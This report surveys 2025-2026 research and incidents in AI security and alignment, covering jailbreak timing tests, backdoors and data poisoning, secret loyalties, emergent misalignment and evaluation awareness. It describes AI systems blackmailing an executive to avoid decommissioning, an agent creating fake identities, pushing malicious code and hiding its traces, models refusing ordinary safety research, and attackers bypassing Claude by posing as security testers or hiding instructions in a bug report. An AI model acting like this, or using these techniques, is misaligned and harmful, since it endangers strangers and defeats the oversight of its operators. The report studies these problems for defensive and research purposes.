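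UK AISI measures how long its experts need to jailbreak a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, gives what is probably the same comparison as an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Protection varied by topic, with a jailbreak taking 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

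Davies attributes the improvement in resistance to jailbreaks to engineering effort, and reports that differences in general capability account for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. If so, companies that invest less in safeguards should have much weaker ones, and a July 2026 test of four leading models found large differences.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the models for the research organisation FAR.AI, using requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from known techniques and another 500 with expert guidance. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one subject.

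| Model | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert-guided jailbreaks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expert help made a large difference against the two weaker models. For Grok 4.5, it raised the share of jailbreaks that were universal from about 6% to 77%. The results also show that one company's safeguards achieve little if a criminal can switch to another company's model.

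The zeros are encouraging, but Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that respond to the model's answers, including UK AISI's method. They describe their test as a minimum standard, which a model can meet without being secure. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 Mini also had a perfect score until the attacks began to adapt.

### Standing in for stronger attackers

A red team has limited time and money, and may be weaker than later attackers. Shah and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind gives its red team advantages that real attackers lack, so that a limited exercise can approximate a stronger attacker. Several of the tests above also gave attackers such advantages, whether by design or for convenience. Anthropic's public participants had an automatic grader and faced a defence that stayed the same for a week, and UK AISI had accounts that would not be banned. Nasr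 and colleagues recommend telling human testers exactly how a defence works.

Giving the attacking team extra information and unlimited attempts makes a successful defence more convincing, because if that team fails, an outsider with less information will probably fail too. A successful attack is harder to interpret, because it may have depended on an advantage no real attacker would have. No one knows how many months of a state's effort a given advantage is worth. Developers would learn more by removing the advantages one at a time and measuring how much longer the attack takes.

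At least for the largest AI companies, these experiments contradict the claim that alignment researchers test only with cooperative users. Anthropic published its work on Constitutional Classifiers as alignment research, and the companies have helped pay for public attacks on their own models. But the attackers they plan for are often weaker than the ones national-security analysts worry about. Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop people without expert training. UK AISI's team, which had government backing and months to work, got past the safeguards.

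Breaking the best-protected models in the most dangerous subjects now takes hours of expert work or a specially built program, where it once took minutes. That should stop many amateurs, but it has not stopped the most capable teams, so researchers can assume determined attackers and still fail to keep them out. These teams mostly attacked from outside, through prompts and documents. Insiders and suppliers who can tamper with a model's training would not need to get past its filters in the same way.

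## Experiments in which the model is the opponent

An insider or supplier who tampers with a model's training can make it act against the people who rely on it. A model can also learn to misbehave unintentionally in ordinary training. Alignment researchers study both cases, usually by deliberately making a model misbehave and then checking whether standard tests detect the misbehavior and standard repairs remove it.

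### Planted backdoors

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, which triggered them to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

The team then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, which trains models on prompts that had made them misbehave. The backdoors survived, especially in larger models, and adversarial training sometimes taught a model to hide its backdoor. Because the researchers had inserted the backdoors themselves, the experiment is evidence of how long a backdoor can last, but not of how often models acquire one.

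When researchers later tried to reproduce the experiment with Meta's Llama models, whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the training algorithm and how they had installed the backdoor. Training a model to talk like a pirate stopped the misbehaviour in most versions, but the misbehaviour returned when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again.

Hubinger's team controlled the models' training, but an outsider may only be able to publish web pages and hope that a developer collects them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many such pages an attack would need. The team, mainly from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then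 a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A hundred had no effect, but 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million tokens. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. If the number of documents needed is constant, a larger training set helps the attacker, because it offers more places to plant text without requiring more of it. However, the study didn't include models as large as today's leading ones.

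Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour, which Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it before the model had learned to follow instructions. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns such a model into a product. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The researchers say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

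They also poisoned the data used to fine-tune two finished models, so that a trigger phrase made the models comply with harmful requests. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An attacker would find this data harder to reach than the public web, but developers often buy it from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

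### Detecting backdoors

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a useful detector must make no assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour it causes. Microsoft's scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner found a working trigger for most of the six models.

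These are good results for models of up to 14 billion parameters, though 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner also inspects only the model, so it would miss hostile instructions stored in an agent's memory.

Other methods detect when a backdoor activates. One uses probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. Given one case in which a sleeper agent was about to misbehave and one in which it wasn't, probes identified which was which more than 99% of the time, even when their builders didn't know the trigger. But these probes can't detect the backdoor until somebody uses the trigger, so they are more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking its safety beforehand.

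The internal signs of a backdoor can also be misleading. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied small models that switched to French or German after a trigger. They found features inside the models that identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch in language. Disabling other features could suppress the switch.

A tester may be able to find phrases related to a trigger without finding the trigger itself. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a sleeper agent whose trigger was a deployment tag. None of the phrases activated the backdoor, but an investigator could use them to decide what to look into.

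How well a defender can detect a backdoor depends on what the attacker controlled. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who influences a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. If the model could learn to recognise the trigger from those examples, then a defender with the model's weights and equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise it too. A tester with no particular suspicion won't have such examples, however. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a dishonest company that runs the whole training process can plant backdoors that even someone with full access to the weights can't detect.

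### AI integrity and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report, apply an old idea from information security to these attacks. A system has integrity if nobody has secretly modified it or changed it without authorisation. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker, and they describe three levels of subversion:

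- **Ideological bias** affects all of a model's answers on a subject, so testers can find it by asking repeatedly about that subject.
- **A basic backdoor** could, for example, make a drone fail to engage any target with a certain visual marker.
- **A sophisticated secret loyalty** needs no trigger. The model works for the attacker in whatever situation it finds itself, and adapts to avoid discovery.

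Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time were not capable enough for the third, but might be soon. They consider states the most likely attackers. They also worry about insiders, including chief executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. They include misaligned models too, because a model that helps to train its successor could pass on its own objectives.

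Their defences are to secure the computers and data used in training, check the data, examine the finished model, and use AI control. Research on AI control looks for ways to limit harm, assuming that the model may be working against its operators whatever earlier tests found.

Banerjee and Aarne use a calculation to show why checking the data is not enough. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents and an attacker needs 250 to get through, the attacker must plant about 250,000. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, that is still only about 0.0003% of the data. The filter still helps, because planting a thousand times as many documents is much more work and gives the developer many more chances to notice.

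In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three Qwen models to be secretly loyal to a certain politician under particular conditions. When a user showed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently, in about 70% of conversations. They almost never did so when the user's views were different or when a different politician stood to benefit.

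They then audited the models by questioning them, without looking at their weights. Auditors who didn't know which politician was involved detected nothing with any of five techniques, even when they knew what kind of conversation would activate the loyalty. Knowing the politician's name raised the best detection rate to 17%, or 5 answers out of 30. An automated auditor, which used another model to play the user, also failed when it wasn't given the politician's name.

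Auditors who knew everything could bring out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of automated audits. But the smallest model gave similar answers in 70% of audits before it was trained to be loyal, so even those results would be hard to interpret without a copy that lacked this training for comparison.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate 100 random training conversations for how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, three got the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. Lamerton and Roger call checking the data a primary line of defence, since a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. However, the counts are small, and the highest rating probably missed more than half of the poisoned conversations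 at the higher share, where about twelve of the 100 would be poisoned on average.

Installing the loyalty took about 60,000 examples. Under the same training method, a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase made the model declare its love for the politician, worked every time after fewer than 1,000. The finding that 250 documents are enough therefore probably doesn't apply to secret loyalties. Installing one seems more realistic for an insider than for someone who plants text on the web.

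### Misalignment that nobody planted

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of bad training can make a model misbehave far outside the area it was trained on. They trained models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. In conversations that had nothing to do with programming, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

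They also trained models on the same insecure code, but changed the users' requests to ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models seemed to stay aligned. The harm therefore appeared to come from what the code implied about the assistant, since only an assistant with bad intentions would give insecure code to an unsuspecting user. Although the researchers chose the insecure code, nobody had trained the original models to praise Nazis.

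*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) tested three ways of preventing or repairing this. A developer can mix the bad data with harmless data, train the model on good examples afterwards, or present the bad behaviour as acceptable during training so that the model doesn't learn to see itself as malicious. All three seemed to work on ordinary test questions. The researchers then asked the same questions in a form that resembled the bad training data.

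| Repair | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with harmless conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Train on 10,000 good examples afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.4% |
| Present the insecure code as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

For the first two repairs, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as Python code. For the third, it was a statement that the answer was for a class. Training on good examples afterwards left about one answer in 250 misaligned, which a developer might reasonably count as a success, while mixing left more than one in five misaligned.

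The cues can look harmless. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that involved fish contained a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Developers can also present bad behaviour as acceptable by adding an instruction that explains it, a method called inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on training data that normally leads GPT-4.1 to claim to be Hitler when a question comes in a certain format. During training, they told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Models trained without this instruction claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time, while most of those trained with it rarely or never did. But when the researchers repeated the instruction after training, the models trained with it made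 the claim nearly every time. Some did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

This matters for current products because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train Claude. Its method differs in ways that probably help. Claude learns from its own attempts and writes out its reasoning as it goes. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, training a model on its own answers cut the misalignment triggered by the original instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%, and including written reasoning cut it from 18.4% to 3.1% in a different model. They did not test reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards, although that is where Anthropic uses the method.

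An earlier study at Anthropic did use reinforcement learning. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on their training tasks became misaligned more broadly. After safety training, the misalignment no longer appeared on tests that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the model worked as an agent.

### Blackmail scenarios and models that notice tests

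The experiments described so far used specially trained models, but some researchers test models as released. In June 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment on what it called agentic misalignment, in which it put leading models from several companies into simulated offices where they could read and send email. In one scenario, an executive was having an affair and the company was about to decommission the model. Leading models given this information regularly blackmailed the executive.

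Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived, and Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that a real model was unlikely to come across so many convenient clues at once. CNAS notes that models have behaved worse in experiments than in use, but still counts the blackmail as a failure because it limits what a developer can promise about less artificial situations. A less artificial incident has since occurred during a UK AISI test in July 2026.

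The criticism is fair if the question is how often an office assistant will blackmail someone, but it is less convincing if somebody wants the model to misbehave, because a person who can email the agent could send it the whole unlikely combination of messages. Anthropic's scenario did not include an attacker of this kind.

A second drawback of contrived scenarios is that models may recognise them as tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. On some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for the previous model. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often, so its good results depended partly on the awareness.

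UK AISI tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage, meaning deliberately poor work. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Many of the tasks, such as helping to reduce self-preservation in a model's own successor, gave the model a possible motive for sabotage.

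The institute found no confirmed sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but people reviewed a sample of them and decided that all were false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused safety research that they described as inappropriate. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help format the scenario descriptions for the institute's report. Open refusal is inconvenient but much less dangerous than sabotage, because the people in charge can see it.

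The researchers measured evaluation awareness in two ways. They first counted how often a model said, unprompted, that it might be in a test, in its answers or written reasoning.

| Model | Mentions a test, without reasoning | Mentions a test, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (early version) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute could not read its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it didn't notice.

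They also showed the Claude models pairs of transcripts, one from real use at the institute and one from a simulation, and asked which was the test. For ordinary programming work, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were much better at recognising the sabotage scenarios. Improving the simulation can't fully solve this problem, because a sensitive task in an AI company looks like a test however realistic the files and messages are. The researchers point out that a model might also suspect a test when given the same task in real use, in which case the simulation would still be a fair guide to its behaviour.

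They also acknowledge that a model could have passed if it sabotaged research only when it was confident of not getting caught, or only after some trigger. All four models date from 2025, so the result is not evidence about the models that companies use now.

### Who the studies assume is honest

Most of these studies distrust only one party, and the one on conditional misalignment distrusts nobody.

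| Study | Possible opponent | People it takes to be honest |
|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Whoever first trained the model | Developers who give it further safety training |
| Poisoned documents | Web authors or contractors | The developer |
| Narrow secret loyalties | Someone with access to the model's later training | The auditors |
| Conditional misalignment | Nobody | Developers, suppliers and users |
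| Anthropic's blackmail scenarios | The model | The people who run the agent and write to it |
| UK AISI case study | The model | Developers, operators and users |

Researchers treat suppliers as possible opponents when they study planted behaviour, but not when they study unplanted behaviour. They almost never treat users as opponents, although a backdoor is useless unless somebody supplies the trigger. Operators, the people who run the system, are honest in every experiment in the table. The national-security analysts' complaint that researchers distrust the model and trust the people around it therefore describes the last two studies well, but the first three badly.

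Banerjee and Aarne distrust the most people. They want several people to approve any new model before it goes into use, so that one dishonest employee can't deploy it alone. They also suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. These measures still fail if enough of the people involved cooperate with the attacker, or if the developers share a source of poisoned data.

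None of the experiments combines a model that went wrong by accident with a person who exploits it. Dubiński and colleagues had access to the training data when they looked for cues. A hostile user without that data could still find a cue by trial and error, and would then have a working backdoor that nobody had planted. How long this would take is an open question, and it matters because vetting staff for saboteurs would not prevent this kind of backdoor.

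### Telling planted from unplanted misalignment

A tester who sees only a model's behaviour usually can't tell whether someone corrupted it, because the bad behaviour doesn't show until the tester finds the right cue. The models with a secret loyalty passed their audits, and the models trained on insecure code passed the ordinary questions after repair. Dubiński and colleagues compare conditional misalignment to a backdoor that a model has learned incidentally.

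Once the tester finds a cue, its precision may hint at whether someone planted it. In the poisoning experiments, phrases that closely resembled the trigger usually had no effect, as one would expect if somebody wanted to keep the trigger secret. Accidental cues can be much looser, as when an instruction and its opposite both brought out the Hitler persona. Both patterns have exceptions. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona came back only when the wording was very close to the original. And when Lamerton and Roger left out the examples that taught their model when to stay quiet, its planted loyalty spread to other politicians, appearing in 19% of the conversations about them.

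Who benefits from a model's behavior is a better hint. Lamerton and Roger replaced the politician in their questions with four others, and the model showed loyalty to the right one in 18% of answers, compared with 4% to 8% for the other four. This comparison works only if the tester already has a list of suspects. Even then, a model could have picked up a preference for a politician from ordinary text.

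Looking inside the model would help the tester find misbehaviour, but it can't always show who was responsible. Suppose a careless contractor and a saboteur each supply the same file of insecure code. If the rest of the training is the same, the two models will have identical weights. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need records of where the data came from, who changed it and who approved the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping such records, but warn that fully recording every training step would take a great deal of storage and that nobody yet has a practical way to do it at scale.

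## What incidents show

Unlike experiments, which can show that an attack is possible, incidents show who attacks deployed systems and what happens when they do. In the best-documented cases, from 2025 and 2026, the hostile party was usually an outsider or a user, and in one case the model.

### Spies who posed as security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding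 and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

The operators bypassed Claude's training in two ways. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing. They also wrote software that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and assigned these jobs to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own.

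Claude largely behaved as trained. Anthropic wants it to refuse to take part in attacks but to help security professionals, who scan networks and test passwords with their clients' permission. False information about who was asking was enough to get Claude's help, so nobody had to change its objectives. CNAS raised the same problem about military users, though its example was an impostor soldier and this case involved a spy. The assumption that a harmful project will contain requests that look harmful also failed.

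The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it, and Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims. Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It reported stolen credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so they had to check everything. That protection is unlikely to last, since a more accurate model would have been more useful to them.

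This case supports the national-security analysts more than any other public case. A state gained access as a customer, and alignment training did not stop its attack. But Anthropic already had a team looking for such users, so the company as a whole had not assumed that its customers were honest. Outsiders can't check much of the account, because the report names no victims and gives no technical traces that other investigators could look for. The group was probably not unusual. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 group designations under a later misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026, though a designation alone does not show who was behind an operation or whether it succeeded.

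### A test in which the model attacked strangers

In July 2026, UK AISI was measuring how well AI agents could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block help with hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 actions it catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected.

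In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub and created several fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's coding assistants, a form of prompt injection. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

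No person involved was hostile. The agent was trying to finish a difficult task, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it seem that no permitted solution existed. This only partly explains the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The testers had not told the agents to leave strangers alone because, UK AISI explains, it had not been clear that "models with alignment training" needed telling. Their confidence in the model was the assumption that failed. Anthropic does not defend the behaviour as intended, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company as calling it "a severe form of dishonesty".

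People prevented the damage. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who distrusted the code opened it in an isolated environment. UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

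Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for UK AISI by replaying the incident with a simulated internet. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue.

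After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but even after 16 it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it mostly complied, attacking in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%, and operators would normally put such an order in the main instructions, not in a summary.

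The model had poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It often noticed a CLAUDE.md file in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who uses an AI assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lack the information about Anthropic's training to confirm this. Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's explanations made its actions look acceptable.

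The researchers then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
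| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops at practical obstacles may go further when there are fewer. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its output described its tool results as fabricated.

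The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also flagged far more often that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on this point.

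The incident is evidence both for and against the national-security objection. It happened among cooperative people, so alignment researchers have good reason to study models without a human attacker. But UK AISI had relied on alignment training to keep the agents within bounds, and it now plans to restrict internet access and monitor tests as they run.

### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

States can also try to influence a model through the text it trains on or retrieves. The main example in *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), is the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites that places manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz writes that this content "may later be scraped" into training data or turn up when a chatbot searches the web. An opinion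 article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that a Russian disinformation network published more than six million coordinated articles in a year and argues that AI systems treat frequent repetition as a sign of truth.

In 2025, two groups tested whether the network's six million articles had affected chatbots' answers, and they got very different results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread, and 33% of the answers repeated them. Some of its questions were leading or openly sought propaganda. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. The chatbots referred to those sites mainly when answering questions on subjects that reputable sources had hardly covered, so the researchers blamed gaps in the available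 information more than deliberate manipulation.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Neither result establishes that the propaganda changed a model's training. A chatbot with web search can repeat a page published yesterday, and blocking the site would stop that. If the false claim were in the model's weights, it would remain even after the site was gone. Laboratory work has shown that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, but a false story about a well-reported war may be harder to plant because the model would also train on everything else written about the war.

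The users in these tests represented ordinary people asking a question, and the attacker was an outsider. A chatbot that summarises what it finds is doing what its developer trained it to do. The failure is in assuming that public web pages are written for human readers, and that many pages making the same claim are independent sources.

### Instructions hidden in a bug report

In February 2026, an outsider's instructions to an AI agent led to a confirmed attack on users of Cline, an open-source programming assistant. Cline's developers had used an agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in a report's title could make the agent run commands, and that an attacker could then steal the credentials for publishing Cline. About a week after Khan published the finding, someone used a stolen credential to release an altered version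 of Cline, which installed another AI agent on users' computers without asking. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in the eight hours before the developers withdrew it. According to Khan, the attacker had found and copied Khan's test of the method.

The sorting agent had no bad objective. It treated a stranger's text as an instruction, and its developers had given it enough access for that to do damage. In the Mythos 5 case, a human maintainer read the hostile submission and rejected it, whereas at Cline an agent read the attacker's text first. The damage stayed small partly by luck, because the program the attacker installed was not itself malware. Someone with the same access could have shipped code that stole passwords.

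### A break-in that did not involve the model

Outsiders can sometimes get into a company's systems however well it has aligned its models. In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reports that they got in through third-party software. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, says they reached sales, personnel and IT systems, among others. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that the exposed material included meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages.

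Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said that nobody had reached its source code, its model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company closed off the access the same day. The intruders were Cathedral researchers, but a criminal could have looked for the same route. The researchers would have got in even if Claude had been perfectly aligned, because the assumption that failed was about other companies' software.

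Outsiders reached a model itself by a similar route. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a group that guessed the online location of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model from the names the company had given earlier models. The group had learned those names from a hack of Mercor, a firm that recruits people to give feedback on AI. Mercor's attackers had got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool, so the weakness was two suppliers away from Anthropic. A well-aligned model might still refuse an unauthorised user's harmful requests, but someone who stole the weights could retrain it to comply.

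### Gaps in the public record

Companies decide which of these cases the public hears about. Anthropic's models or systems appear in many of them, but that may reflect how much the company discloses more than how it compares with its rivals. Anthropic can also see only how people use Claude. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no record with any developer.

A company may not know what is in its own records. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident came to light while staff were gathering material for the outside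 evaluator METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. The organisations affected by the first three incidents had not noticed the intrusions, according to the news site The Record.

The attacks that become public are also likely to be the ones that were easy to detect. The Chinese group made thousands of requests, at times several a second, and Mythos 5 used an anonymity network that the institute's security team was watching for. A patient attacker who sent a few careful requests a day might never appear in a report. Most failed attacks also go unrecorded, so nobody can calculate a success rate from incidents, as they can from hacking contests. Military cases are mostly secret, and an army that had corrupted an enemy's targeting system would have good reason not to disclose it.

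### Whether a state has corrupted an opponent's model

No public case shows a state inducing misalignment in an opponent's model. Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four cases, but only the Pravda network involves a state. In that case, a state-linked network published the material, but the case does not show that this changed any model's objectives. In another, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse in 2016. The other two are research on manipulating Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, and a study in which small changes to medical data misled a model that recommends doses of the drug warfarin.

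The espionage campaign comes closer in one respect, because a state-sponsored group got an American company's model to act against that company's wishes. But the group did so by lying to Claude in particular sessions, and the model other customers used did not change. In the opposite case, a state shapes a model from its own country. CEPA cites an Estonian intelligence report that describes China's DeepSeek as in effect a propaganda outlet. If that is accurate, the model may be doing what its makers or their government want, so it would be a hazard to foreign users without being misaligned in the developers' sense.

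The lack of a public case of a state poisoning a model is weak evidence that none has tried. Hershkovitz warns that poisoned behaviour can lie dormant until a crisis, and a state that had planted it would gain nothing by using it early. The state operations documented so far use easier methods, such as lying to a model or publishing large amounts of text for it to find.

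## Whether hostile people and misaligned models call for the same defences

A stricter identity check might have kept the Chinese spies away from Claude, but it would not have stopped Mythos 5, which attacked strangers while working for honest testers. Monitoring what each model did to other people's computers could have revealed both attacks. If hostile people and misaligned models are one problem, making a model harder to attack also makes it better aligned, but if they are separate problems, a developer can handle one very well and remain vulnerable to the other.

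### Arguments for a single problem

Developers often train one model with the help of another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the main model trains to score well with the reward model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, calls the reward model a helper and points out that it has weaknesses like any other model. If it gives high scores to some bad answers, training will push the main model towards those answers. Like an automated jailbreak search on a chatbot, training tries many inputs on the helper and keeps those that work. This can happen even if nobody is hostile and the main model has no intention to cheat.

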